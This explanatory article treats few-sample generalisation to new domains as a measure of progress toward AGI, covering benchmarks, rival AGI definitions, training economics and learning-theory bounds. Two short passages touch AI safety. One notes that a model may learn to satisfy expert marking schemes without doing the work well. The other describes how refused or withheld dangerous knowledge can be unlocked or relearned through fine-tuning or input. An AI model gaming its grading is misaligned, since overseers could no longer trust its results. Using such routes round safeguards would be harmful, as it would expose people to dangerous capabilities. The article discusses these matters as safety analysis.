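# Few-sample generalisation to new domains as a measure of progress toward AGI

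## What is few-sample generalisation to a new domain?

Few-sample generalisation to a new domain is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to become competent at a kind of task outside its training, using few examples or little experience of that task. People do this routinely. For example, someone who has played a dozen board games can usually join a thirteenth after reading a page of rules and playing a trial round. Two recurring questions in the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI) are how well AI systems can do the same and how much it matters where they cannot. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work, and some researchers include few-sample generalisation in the definition. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the third in its series of reasoning tests for AI, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) defines AGI as the capacity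 to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human would.

### Basic terms

A sample is one unit of the data a learner receives, such as a worked example, a word of text, or one action and its observed result. A learner is more sample-efficient the less data it needs to reach a stated level of performance. The level must be stated because a learner can reach a passing grade quickly and still take very long to reach mastery. To generalise is to do well on cases absent from the training data. A domain is a family of tasks that share rules, objects and goals, such as one game, one programming language or one job. A domain is new to a system if the system cannot do the domain's tasks just by recalling or blending earlier solutions.

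That last condition is hard to verify. AI companies rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders rely on proxies. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted public code repositories on GitHub to find programming languages that models had barely seen. They found 684,596 repositories tagged Python and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like a play.

Most systems in this debate today are large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. At their most basic, they predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

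Developers first pretrain the model by running a huge, general body of text through it and adjusting its weights to improve its predictions. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3, which it introduced in 2020, on 300 billion tokens (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

Fine-tuning means training a model's weights further on data from one domain. Brown and colleagues say it usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and someone has to collect a new set for every new task.

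In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward, and adjusts to earn more of it. With language models, this often means letting the model attempt a problem many times, checking the answers automatically, and strengthening whatever produced the right ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the model must already have some chance of succeeding, because otherwise there are no successful attempts to strengthen.

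In-context learning does not change the model's weights. Instead, the user puts instructions or worked examples into the model's input, and the model continues from them. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which state the task without examples, from one-shot prompts, which include one worked example, and few-shot prompts, which include several.

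### Three quantities of data

People who disagree about how much data AI needs may be counting different things. Total training data is everything that has gone into a system's weights. Adaptation data is the additional data that the trained system needs to become competent in one more domain. Within-attempt experience is what the system uses during a single attempt at a task, such as the moves it makes in an unfamiliar game before it works out how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* measures how much within-attempt experience a system needs. The system enters a small game with no instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. Only actions that affect the game count, so a system isn't penalised for how much it reasons or how much training it has had.

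A system can use a lot of data by one of these measures and little by another. Suppose an educated adult and a language model each encounter an unfamiliar programming language. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words between birth and adulthood, while the strongest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The model has therefore used at least 50,000 times as much total training data as the person.

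A person learning a new programming language reads some of the manual, writes a few small programs, and fixes whatever the compiler (the software that checks code and makes it runnable) rejects. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had language models do much the same with Cangjie, a language that Huawei released in June 2024 and for which very little public code exists. From memory alone, the Chinese model Qwen3-Max solved 7.7% of 155 short programming problems. When it could search the manual and run code, for at most fifteen turns per problem, it solved 73.6%. With the manual but no way to run code, it solved 53.6%, so running code added about twenty percentage points. Fifteen turns is very little experience, and few people would get far in a new language with less.

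The comparison makes the model look better than it is in one respect, because an adult would remember the rules from one problem to the next. In Shen and colleagues' set-up, the model starts each problem with only the problem statement, so it has to look up the same rules again. The problems were also short and self-contained, and it is an open question whether the method would work for a whole software project.

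For a model to retain new knowledge, it usually has to be fine-tuned, which requires adaptation data. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, did this for FORM, a language that particle physicists use for very large algebraic calculations. Without documentation, every large model tested failed all of 100 open-ended FORM tasks. These were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and did not include the strongest commercial models. Chargeishvili then fine-tuned a small model on 4,633 examples, most of them programs that a larger language model had written and that ran successfully in FORM. Training took about 35 minutes on one chip. The fine-tuned model wrote working FORM code more often than models up to about 90 times its size, even when those models were given a syntax guide.

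Patel writes that an AI, even after pretraining, needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person does not. This claim is too strong for short exercises in Cangjie, where a manual and a compiler were enough. The claim fits FORM better, at least when the goal is a model that can use the language without looking it up.

### Degrees of novelty

Learning a task from a few samples is stronger evidence of generalisation when the task is further from what the learner already knows. The closest case is a new instance of a known task, such as a spam filter classifying a new email. A new task in a known domain is further away, such as when an experienced Python programmer writes a chess program for the first time. A new domain is further still, because its rules, objects or goals are unfamiliar.

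François Chollet, the AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, described similar levels of generalisation in 2019, in the paper that also proposed a formal measure of intelligence. Local generalisation is handling new cases of a task, or of a fixed set of tasks, after seeing a dense sample of similar cases. Broad generalisation is handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee, as a robot would if it could make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation, which humans are capable of, is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. These levels describe a system's abilities rather than a task's demands, but they correspond roughly to the degrees of novelty, and few-sample generalisation to a new domain belongs at or near the top.

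Success at one level of generalisation is weak evidence of success at the next. On 664 fully specified FORM computations similar to its training examples, Chargeishvili's small model produced exactly the right output 97.7% of the time. On the open-ended tasks, 83% of its programs ran, but on the 89 tasks with a determinate output, only 18% matched the reference. Matching it was hard because many of the instructions left room for interpretation, and the best of the large models managed only 5.6%. Still, the drop is steep for tasks in the same language. A second version of the model, trained only on fully specified computations, did substantially worse on the open-ended tasks than the version trained on a broader mix.

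New domains also differ in how much they resemble what a model already knows. Cangjie is a general-purpose programming language that shares many features with older ones, so a model that knows Java probably already knows much of what it needs. Sharma and Chopra chose five esoteric languages that lack this overlap. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change it, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved all 80 test problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, with documentation in the prompt, no model scored above 11.2%, even when it could read the error messages and revise its program up to five times. Three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

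The inventors of these languages deliberately made them awkward, which would slow a person down too, so part of that gap is not due to novelty. The models were also from the GPT-5.4 generation, which stronger ones have since replaced. But the contrast with Cangjie is so large that "it learned an unfamiliar programming language" is almost useless as a description unless the language is named.

### From one-shot images to general models

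Work on learning from very few examples is older than language models. In *A Bayesian approach to unsupervised one-shot learning of object categories*, Li, Fergus and Perona (2003) taught a program to recognise kinds of object from one to five images, when the usual methods needed thousands. A fuller paper, *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (2006), extended the tests to 101 categories. The method relied on a prior, which is what a learner assumes or knows before it sees any data from the new domain. A category model with four visual parts had 107 parameters, far too many to estimate from a single photograph. So the program first learned a few other categories from many images and summarised which parameter values were plausible. It could then learn a new category by using a single image to adjust that summary, even if the earlier categories were unrelated to the new one.

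*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) gave the field a common test built on Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. In the main task, the learner sees one image of a new character and must find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. People had an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 13.5% for a convolutional network, the kind of neural network that then dominated image recognition, and 3.3% for the paper's own method, Bayesian program learning. This method represents each character as a small program that draws it, using pen strokes and the relations between them. Given a single image, it searches for the programs most likely to have produced that image, then scores how well each would account for a candidate match. The programs could also draw new examples, which human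 judges distinguished from people's drawings with 52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

The method adapted to each new character from a single image, but it also had background data on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets, with recordings of how people had drawn them, and a built-in assumption that characters are drawn with a pen. That assumption accounted for much of its accuracy. When Lake and colleagues cut the background data to five alphabets, their method's error rate was still only about 4%, while the convolutional network's rose above 22%. Later neural networks scored much better, but often on an easier version of the test, as *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) showed. One network with a 4.0% error rate on the easier version had 13.7% on the original, and about 30% with five background alphabets. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*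 (2021) still treated Bayesian program learning as the method to beat on the original task without artificially enlarged training data.

All of this skill was limited to handwriting. Brown and colleagues tested few-sample generalisation in a more general model, GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They left its weights unchanged, put typically 10 to 100 worked examples into its input, and tried it on more than two dozen language datasets. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with several, ahead of systems that other groups had fine-tuned for such questions. On some other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, GPT-3 did little better than chance. Larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones, which was a reason to expect the ability to grow with scale.

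The prior now came from pretraining, which took 300 billion tokens, 1,500 times the 200 million words in Patel's estimate for a person. Brown and colleagues listed this poor sample efficiency among the model's limitations. They were also unsure how much GPT-3 was learning from its examples. A model can learn a new task from a few examples, or it can merely use them to recognise which familiar task the user wants. GPT-3 seems to have done the second on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Examples raised its score there from 76.2% to 86.4%, apparently in good part by showing that the answer should be exactly one word. The ability to translate must also come from pretraining. Using a made-up word correctly after a single definition looks more like learning on the spot. Brown and colleagues placed tasks along a spectrum between these cases, and added that nobody knows quite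 where human learning falls on it either.

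## Why is it treated as a central axis of progress toward AGI?

Many AI researchers care whether a model learned to translate from the examples in its prompt or could do it already, although a user who wants a passage translated has no reason to. Some researchers think that intelligence is efficient learning. Others think that much valuable work offers only a few examples to learn from, or that an AI able to learn from so few would be hard to keep safe. The main opposing view is that a developer can profitably train a model on nearly every task worth doing, even if this wastes enormous amounts of data.

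### The argument from definition

When a person plays chess well, onlookers infer general intelligence, because the player must have used some broader ability to learn the game. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this inference fails for machines, because their developers may have reached the same standard another way. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but neither the program nor the know-how behind it carried over to anything except similar board games. Developers can "buy" skill at a task, as Chollet puts it, by building in knowledge or adding training data, but neither necessarily makes the system better at generalising.

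Chollet illustrates this with a hypothetical program that works as a lookup table. It stores millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough stored situations, the program can reach any level of skill this way. A real example from the same period is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play. It beat top human players, but within days of its public release, less accomplished players had found reliable ways to beat it.

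Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks demand. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at tasks that neither could prepare for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation built its definition of AGI on this idea, and adds on its website that an AGI must be able to adapt to problems its developers did not anticipate.

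The Foundation has also offered a different test, under which AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI (ARC Prize, 2025). This test depends only on results, so a developer could in principle pass it with a system that learns slowly, by training it on simple tasks so densely that test designers ran out of new ones.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) keep the emphasis on learning but drop the word "general". They argue that humans are specialists who adapt quickly within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for. A modern chess program that is not hard to write can easily beat Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever. Their proposed goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task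 humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills, partly because a list of skills to test would never end.

Learning speed is not quite the same as sample efficiency. A program that plays millions of simulated games overnight learns quickly but uses a very large number of samples. Goldfeder and colleagues count self-play and large-scale exploration in simulation among the ways to surpass human performance, so their goal allows for a learner that needs a lot of data wherever simulation is fast. Learning quickly requires sample efficiency only when each trial takes a long time, as it does with a patient or a factory.

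The argument from definition is close to circular as a reason to put few-sample generalisation at the centre of AGI research, because defining AGI as efficient learning already makes efficient learning central. Chollet acknowledges that other definitions may be valid and that this one is meant to steer research. Chollet also grants that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the system to do the specified task. The argument's point about evidence does not depend on the definition. A high score on one task is weak evidence of a system's ability at neighbouring tasks, unless one knows what knowledge and training went into the score.

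### Jobs with too few trials

*AGI safety from first principles*, a 2020 report on the risks of advanced AI by the researcher Richard Ngo, gives a more practical reason by contrasting two routes to highly capable systems. On the task-based route, developers train for each task separately, much as engineers had to design a separate appliance for each use of electricity. On the generalisation-based route, a system develops broad skills where data is plentiful and then takes on new tasks with little or no task-specific training. GPT-3 was an early sign that the second route might work.

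Ngo thought the task-based approach could achieve a lot where data is plentiful, but would struggle with a job like running a company. Patel notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a standard reinforcement learning method has the model attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. If a strategic decision takes three years to show its results, a thousand attempts would require 3,000 years of running a company, and nobody can reset the company to the same starting point for each attempt. Interviewed by Filan (2022) in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo listed long time horizons, varied environments and scarce data as conditions in which memorising is not enough.

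A defender of the task-based route can answer that a chief executive's job breaks down into tasks, such as reading accounts, drafting plans and negotiating, and that there is plenty of data for most of them. Developers can also simulate companies. Training on these tasks and in simulations would help, but it is less clear that a system competent at each task would judge well when to close a factory, or that a simulated market is enough like a real one for the lessons to transfer.

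A second reply is to accept Ngo's premise but draw a narrower conclusion from it. Adaptation data is scarce because there are few trials of running a particular company in a particular market, but the argument doesn't restrict what the system learned beforehand. A model trained on a vast amount of business history, contract law and management advice might need few trials because of what it has already learned. So the argument supports generalisation to new domains as a requirement for some jobs, but it gives no reason to think that total training data must fall to human levels. GPT-3, Ngo's example of the generalisation-based route, was trained on far more text than any person reads.

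### Local knowledge and the long tail of work

In the economic version of the argument, the data is scarce because few people need the task done. Many tasks depend on knowledge specific to one workplace, such as how the firm's billing system handles refunds, which supplier is always late, or what a client's lawyers will accept. Public text contains almost none of this. A new employee learns it over weeks or months, mostly by doing the job and being corrected.

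Training on a task in advance is worthwhile if the number of uses, multiplied by the gain per use, exceeds the cost of the data and training. Suppose that cost is $1 million and each use saves $5. Training would pay for itself in about a week for a task performed ten million times a year across the economy, but would take a century for one that a single firm performs 2,000 times a year. These figures are invented, but the contrast would hold even if they changed a lot. A learner that needs only ten examples avoids most of the fixed cost, which makes the second task worth automating too.

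*ARC-AGI-3* claims that today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, can automate a domain when the underlying model already knows enough about it and the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Collecting the knowledge and building the checks are expensive, so the ARC Prize Foundation expects automation to follow investment, starting where the return is clearest. It judges many other applications too costly or impractical for now. Patel adds that some jobs, such as software engineering, present people daily with problems far from any training data.

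However, preparing a model for a new domain is getting easier, which weakens the argument. Chargeishvili's FORM model needed only 35 minutes of training, mostly on machine-written examples. For some local knowledge, a firm can skip training and give the model a manual to consult, as Shen and colleagues did with Cangjie.

The remaining difficulty is knowledge that nobody has written down, which a worker absorbs gradually and then keeps. Neither Patel nor the ARC Prize Foundation estimates how much paid work requires it, and the strength of the economic argument depends largely on that share. If the share is a few per cent, slow learners can do almost everything employers pay for, but if nearly every job requires some of this knowledge, a system that can't acquire it will keep needing a person to work alongside it.

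### Abilities that no test listed

Before releasing a model, developers commonly test it for a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The results describe what the model can do with what it has learned so far. If acquiring a new skill takes thousands of specialised examples and a training run, the results will probably stay accurate for a while. But if the model can pick up a skill from a manual and a handful of attempts, its abilities after release depend on what it reads and tries. ARC Prize wants a system that can solve problems its developers did not anticipate, which means the developers can't list in advance everything the system will be able to do.

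Withholding data is a safeguard that depends directly on how slowly models learn. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) studies this approach, in which developers remove text about a dangerous subject from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. This has an advantage over training a model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in place for an attacker who may find a way to unlock it. But the protection lasts only as long as relearning is difficult. Someone who has the model's weights can fine-tune it on the missing material, and someone who has the material can put it straight into the model's input. Both take less effort when the model needs fewer samples. With a very sample-efficient model, developers would have to control its inputs during use as well as its training data, which is much harder.

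This is a good reason for people who work on safety to track sample efficiency, but it does not show that AGI requires it. A slow learner is not necessarily safe either, since its developers may have already trained it on dangerous skills, deliberately or as a by-product of something else. The argument is about how well past tests predict future behaviour. In a comment thread on his website, Dwarkesh Patel writes that if models are already this useful without human-level sample efficiency, then models that had it, and that could also think faster, coordinate better and train on far more data than people, would be "far scarier and wilder".

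### Coverage and its economics

In a June 2026 essay, Patel treats sample efficiency as a major unsolved problem but also explains why AI companies may not need to solve it yet. Their strategy is to supply training data for each valuable task in advance, so that few tasks remain new to the model.

Patel imagines a person who has to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Training that person would make no economic sense, because the reading would take more than a lifetime and the person could then work on only one project at a time. A model can read the repositories in parallel across data centres, and the same weights can then be used in billions of sessions. If a company spent $1 billion on training one skill and customers used it ten billion times, the training would cost ten cents per use. At that scale, training can be worth the money even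 if it wastes 99% of its data.

Coverage also suits much office work because, as Patel notes, many accountants and analysts do the same tasks. Human experts first complete examples of a task, explain their reasoning and write marking schemes. Developers train the model on these, then let it practise in a reinforcement learning environment, which is software that supplies tasks and grades the results.

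An industry now supplies the experts and the environments. Patel cites the job listings of two companies in it, Mercor and Surge. They recruit, among many others, specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write realistic securities filings, and management consultants who draft market research. Patel says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions. A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's website concludes that the scarce input becomes people with rare expertise, whose numbers can't grow as fast as the supply of chips.

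Patel cites AI companies' steep revenue growth as a sign that bringing tasks into the training data is enormously valuable. That seems right, although revenue doesn't show how much of a model's usefulness comes from tasks it trained on and how much from generalisation. Patel also argues that data must be the main driver of progress, because freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The reasoning is that competitors can extract data by querying a rival's model, but can't extract its training tricks. This evidence is weaker, because a short lag could equally come from published research and from staff who move between companies.

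Training data can help cover tasks it doesn't include, because each new batch makes some of them less novel, much as the broader training mix helped Chargeishvili's model with open-ended FORM tasks. With broad enough training, very few tasks could remain that are unlike anything the model has trained on, and the difference between covering tasks and generalising to them would then matter less in practice.

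Some people go further and regard the interest in sample efficiency as a mistake. A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's website compares it to spending a career fixing one's weaknesses instead of using one's strengths. The commenter writes that the human brain proves efficient learning is possible, but not that it makes for the most interesting AI, and that getting there could take $100 trillion of research. Patel replies that companies are right to keep scaling what works, but that the remaining differences between AI and people show what researchers must solve before AGI. The commenter is mostly concerned with where to invest next, and Patel with what AI would still lack even if that money were spent well.

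### What coverage cannot reach

Coverage of a domain depends on being able to tell good attempts from bad ones. This is easier in programming and mathematics, where software can run the code or check the proof. Much of teaching, management and legal advice has no such check, so marking schemes written by experts have to be used instead. A marking scheme rewards only what its writer thought to include, so the model may learn to satisfy the scheme without doing the job well.

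Training a system for each task also requires someone to know about the task beforehand. Tasks can change when a tax authority changes its rules, a company launches a product, or a competitor tries something new. OpenAI Five lost to strategies that players worked out after its training had ended. Retraining can fix this, and for many purposes a delay of some weeks is tolerable. But in a negotiation or a disease outbreak, the situation may be over before the new data exists.

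*ARC-AGI-3* overstates the contrast with people when it asserts that domain knowledge does not limit human reasoning. Most adults, however clever, can't reason their way through a chest X-ray or a corporate tax return. The real difference is that many of them could learn to with a course of study, without anyone first preparing thousands of graded exercises for each of them.

According to Patel, AI companies plan to handle the work that coverage leaves out by first automating AI research, which they hope to do without human-level sample efficiency. The automated researchers would then discover how to learn efficiently. A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's website calls this circular, and another replies that an inefficient searcher can still find an efficient design, though the search would take a lot of resources. The second commenter's argument is stronger, since a designer need not share the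 properties of what it designs. If the plan works, coverage will have led to sample efficiency instead of substituting for it.

### How other definitions would classify a slow learner

Suppose that coverage succeeds and produces a system that does most paid intellectual work at an expert level but needs thousands of examples to learn any skill outside its training. This system is not AGI by the ARC Prize Foundation's definition. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The system probably meets that definition, as long as it needs little supervision.

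Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a much broader measure, universal intelligence, in 2007. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for most. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Slow learning therefore lowers the score automatically, because the agent misses rewards while it works out the rules. Knowledge acquired beforehand carries no penalty, which is a major difference from Chollet's measure.

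The hypothetical system could be worth trillions of dollars and still score poorly. Describing an office takes an extremely long program, so skill at office work adds almost nothing to the sum, and a slow learner loses most in the simple but unfamiliar environments that dominate it. The measure also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Goldfeder and colleagues reject it as a goal because no system with finite resources could perform strongly across so many environments.

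Google DeepMind's scheme is closer to everyday usage. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and by whether their abilities are narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds. A general system is "Competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. Because the scheme grades only performance, a system's grade isn't lowered for heavy use of training data.

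The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the scheme treats metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills, as prerequisites for generality. The hypothetical system's grade depends on how strictly one applies this requirement. The system is an Expert AGI with one weakness if learning counts as one task among many, but an impressive collection of narrow skills if learning is a true prerequisite. The survey also describes a later proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which replaces the choice between narrow and general with five degrees based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. The slow learner would rank high on that scale, which does not consider how slowly a system learned its tasks.

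*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, weights them equally, and tests each with tasks adapted from tests for people. A score of 100% means AGI. Three of the ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, whereas Chollet had argued that tests of generality should leave out abilities acquired through experience, and gave reading and writing as an example.

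Under this scheme, a system that knows much but learns slowly would earn full marks for knowledge. It would lose marks on long-term memory storage, which includes retaining new rules, stories and procedures, and on the part of the reasoning score that tests whether it can infer a hidden rule from simple feedback. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57% overall and zero on memory storage. A model whose only gap was memory storage would score 90%, which would make it look close to AGI even though it would fall short.

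Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that cannot retain new information is generally intelligent in any sense, and thinks that weighting the ten abilities equally hides the problem. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages the scores differently. It raises each score to a power, averages the results and reverses the power, then repeats this for a range of exponents. An exponent of one gives the ordinary average, and lower exponents give more influence to the weakest abilities. As the exponent approaches zero, the result becomes a geometric mean, for which a single zero brings the total to zero, so GPT-5's 57% falls to zero. However, memory storage is different from few-sample learning, because a system could remember every conversation perfectly and still need thousands of attempts to acquire a skill.

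The newest of these schemes, also from Google DeepMind, is *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). In it, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues list ten faculties, including learning, and propose comparing a system's performance on each with that of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They don't combine the results into a single score. In their view, a system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and can't match the generality of human intelligence, so a system below the median in learning would fall short. But they say that researchers have yet to establish what a weakness in a given faculty means for practical work, and that good tests of learning are still missing.

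More evidence about what systems can do will not reconcile these verdicts, because they rest on different definitions of AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition checked, only a performance-based one supported the claim. Definitions based on human psychology or on the efficiency of learning did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results are tentative. Whether or not they hold, the choice of definition has practical consequences, because some contracts give the parties rights that change when AGI arrives. For the hypothetical system, those rights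 would probably change under OpenAI's definition but not under Chollet's.

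## What decides how many examples a learner needs?

Learning from examples means ruling out wrong answers. A learner needs few examples if it starts with few possible answers or if each example rules out many of them. This is true under every definition of AGI, and learning theory can quantify it.

### No learner wins in every world

Suppose a forager knows whether each of nine kinds of mushroom is poisonous and has to guess about a tenth. There are 1,024 ways to label ten kinds as poisonous or safe, and the nine known labels leave two of them, one in which the tenth kind is poisonous and one in which it is safe. If all 1,024 labellings were equally likely at the start, the forager has learned nothing about the tenth kind, and any guess has a 50% chance of being right.

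The no-free-lunch theorems extend this to learning in general. Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, averaged over all possible worlds, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen. This includes methods that look absurd, such as Wolpert's "anti-cross-validation". Cross-validation, a standard technique, compares learning methods on examples kept out of training and picks the best. Anti-cross-validation picks the worst, yet it does better than cross-validation in as many worlds as it does worse.

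The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible worlds, giving each equal weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this amounts to assuming that the training data are no evidence about anything else. In the real world, closely related mushrooms tend to contain the same poisons, so foragers can use what they know about one to judge another. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that the theorems have little direct bearing on practice because almost all possible datasets are noise that no program can compress, whereas real datasets compress well.

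Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even on data they were not designed for. The researchers turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and small image-recognition networks made good predictions from them. The probability GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula that generated it.

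The theorems show that learning from few examples always relies on a prior that happens to fit the world, but they don't show that general-purpose learning is impossible. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that we can justify a learning method only relative to its assumptions.

### A bound on the number of examples

The simplest calculation is for yes-or-no labels, such as whether an email is spam. In lecture notes titled *Theoretical Machine Learning*, Schapire and Mittal (2013) prove that m examples are enough if

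m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here H is the set of rules the learner considers, |H| is the number of rules in it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The user chooses ε, the highest acceptable error rate on new cases, and δ, the acceptable risk of ending up with a rule whose error rate exceeds ε. The learner can then pick any rule in H that fits all m examples.

The bound comes from the chance that a bad rule fits the examples by luck. If ε = 0.1, a rule is bad when it is wrong on more than 10% of cases. Such a rule has less than a 90% chance of fitting one random example, and less than a 0.9^m chance of fitting m of them. For 100 examples, that is about one in 38,000. But if H contains billions of bad rules, some will probably fit all 100. The proof therefore adds up the chances for all the rules in H, and the bound gives a number of examples at which the total is no more than δ.

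Let δ = 0.05, and suppose each rule takes 100 bits (zeros and ones) to write down. There are 2^100 such rules, so ln|H| is 69.3, and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. The bound is 10 × 72.3, or about 720 examples. If a prior narrows the candidates to 1,024 rules, or 10 bits, ln|H| falls to 6.9 and about 100 examples are enough. At this accuracy, each bit of prior knowledge halves the number of candidates and saves about seven examples.

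| Length of rules | Acceptable error (ε) | Acceptable risk (δ) | Sufficient examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 bits | 10% | 5% | about 720 |
| 10 bits | 10% | 5% | about 100 |
| 100 bits | 1% | 5% | about 7,200 |
| 100 bits | 10% | 0.1% | about 760 |

In this table, higher accuracy requires many more examples, but higher confidence requires very few more. The bound also assumes that some rule in H fits all the examples, but often none does, for instance because a patient's symptoms don't fully determine the diagnosis. A weaker aim is then for every rule's error rate on the examples to be within ε of its true error rate. Karlin (2017), in the lecture notes *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, shows that (1/(2ε²)) × ln(2|H|/δ) examples are enough. For rules of 100 bits, this raises the number from about 720 to about 3,650.

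A learner can succeed even when it has infinitely many rules to choose from. For example, suppose each rule has the form "a temperature above t is a fever", where t can be any number. These rules can split a hundred different readings into fever and no fever in only 101 ways, because every t between two neighbouring readings gives the same labels. Schapire and Mittal show that the number of possible labellings can replace |H|. But if the rules can label any m examples in all 2^m ways, the number of examples needed grows faster than the number supplied, so no number is enough. The forager who considers all 1,024 labellings has this problem.

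### Why three grids can be enough

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which Chollet introduced in 2019, is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each example is a pair of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first into the second. Moffitt (2025) writes in *ARC-GEN* that a puzzle typically has three to five examples, and that people without special expertise can solve the vast majority of the puzzles. In an example from one puzzle, the first grid is 15 by 15, with three pink rectangles on a cyan background. The second adds a green border around each rectangle and colours any holes yellow.

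Three examples are far fewer than the bound of 720, but that bound covers the worst case for yes-or-no labels, each of which carries at most one bit. A grid of 225 cells in ten possible colours can carry up to 747 bits. A bad rule can easily get a yes-or-no label right by luck, but it will very rarely get all 225 cells right.

Suppose a wrong rule has at most a one in 2^35 chance, or about one in 34 billion, of producing the correct grid. Its chance of doing so three times is then at most one in 2^105. Even with 2^100 candidate rules, the chance that any wrong one fits all three examples is at most one in 32, or about 3%, so under this assumption three grids can replace 720 labels.

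The assumption fails for rules that are nearly right. "Colour the holes yellow" and "colour the holes yellow unless they exceed ten cells" give identical grids if every hole in the examples has ten cells or fewer. The solver therefore still needs a prior that favours the simpler rule.

A program can also fit every example by storing the answers. The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship asked for the shortest program that solves each of 400 puzzles. To discourage stored answers, the organisers tested the programs on hundreds of newly generated examples per puzzle. Each extra example lengthens a program that stores answers, but not one that applies the real rule.

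### The ideal prior and its cost

A learner does not have to exclude complicated rules altogether. It can give each rule h a weight P(h) before seeing any data, with all the weights adding up to at most one. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

The term ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. A rule with a weight of one in 1,024 takes as many examples to learn as it would if there were only 1,024 rules, even if the learner also allows for infinitely many others. Rules with smaller weights need more examples.

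Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, takes this idea to its limit. The learner considers every possible program that could have produced the data so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the predictions of the programs that fit the data. Its total prediction error, even over an endless sequence, is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program that generates the data. Such a learner would need very little experience in a world with simple laws.

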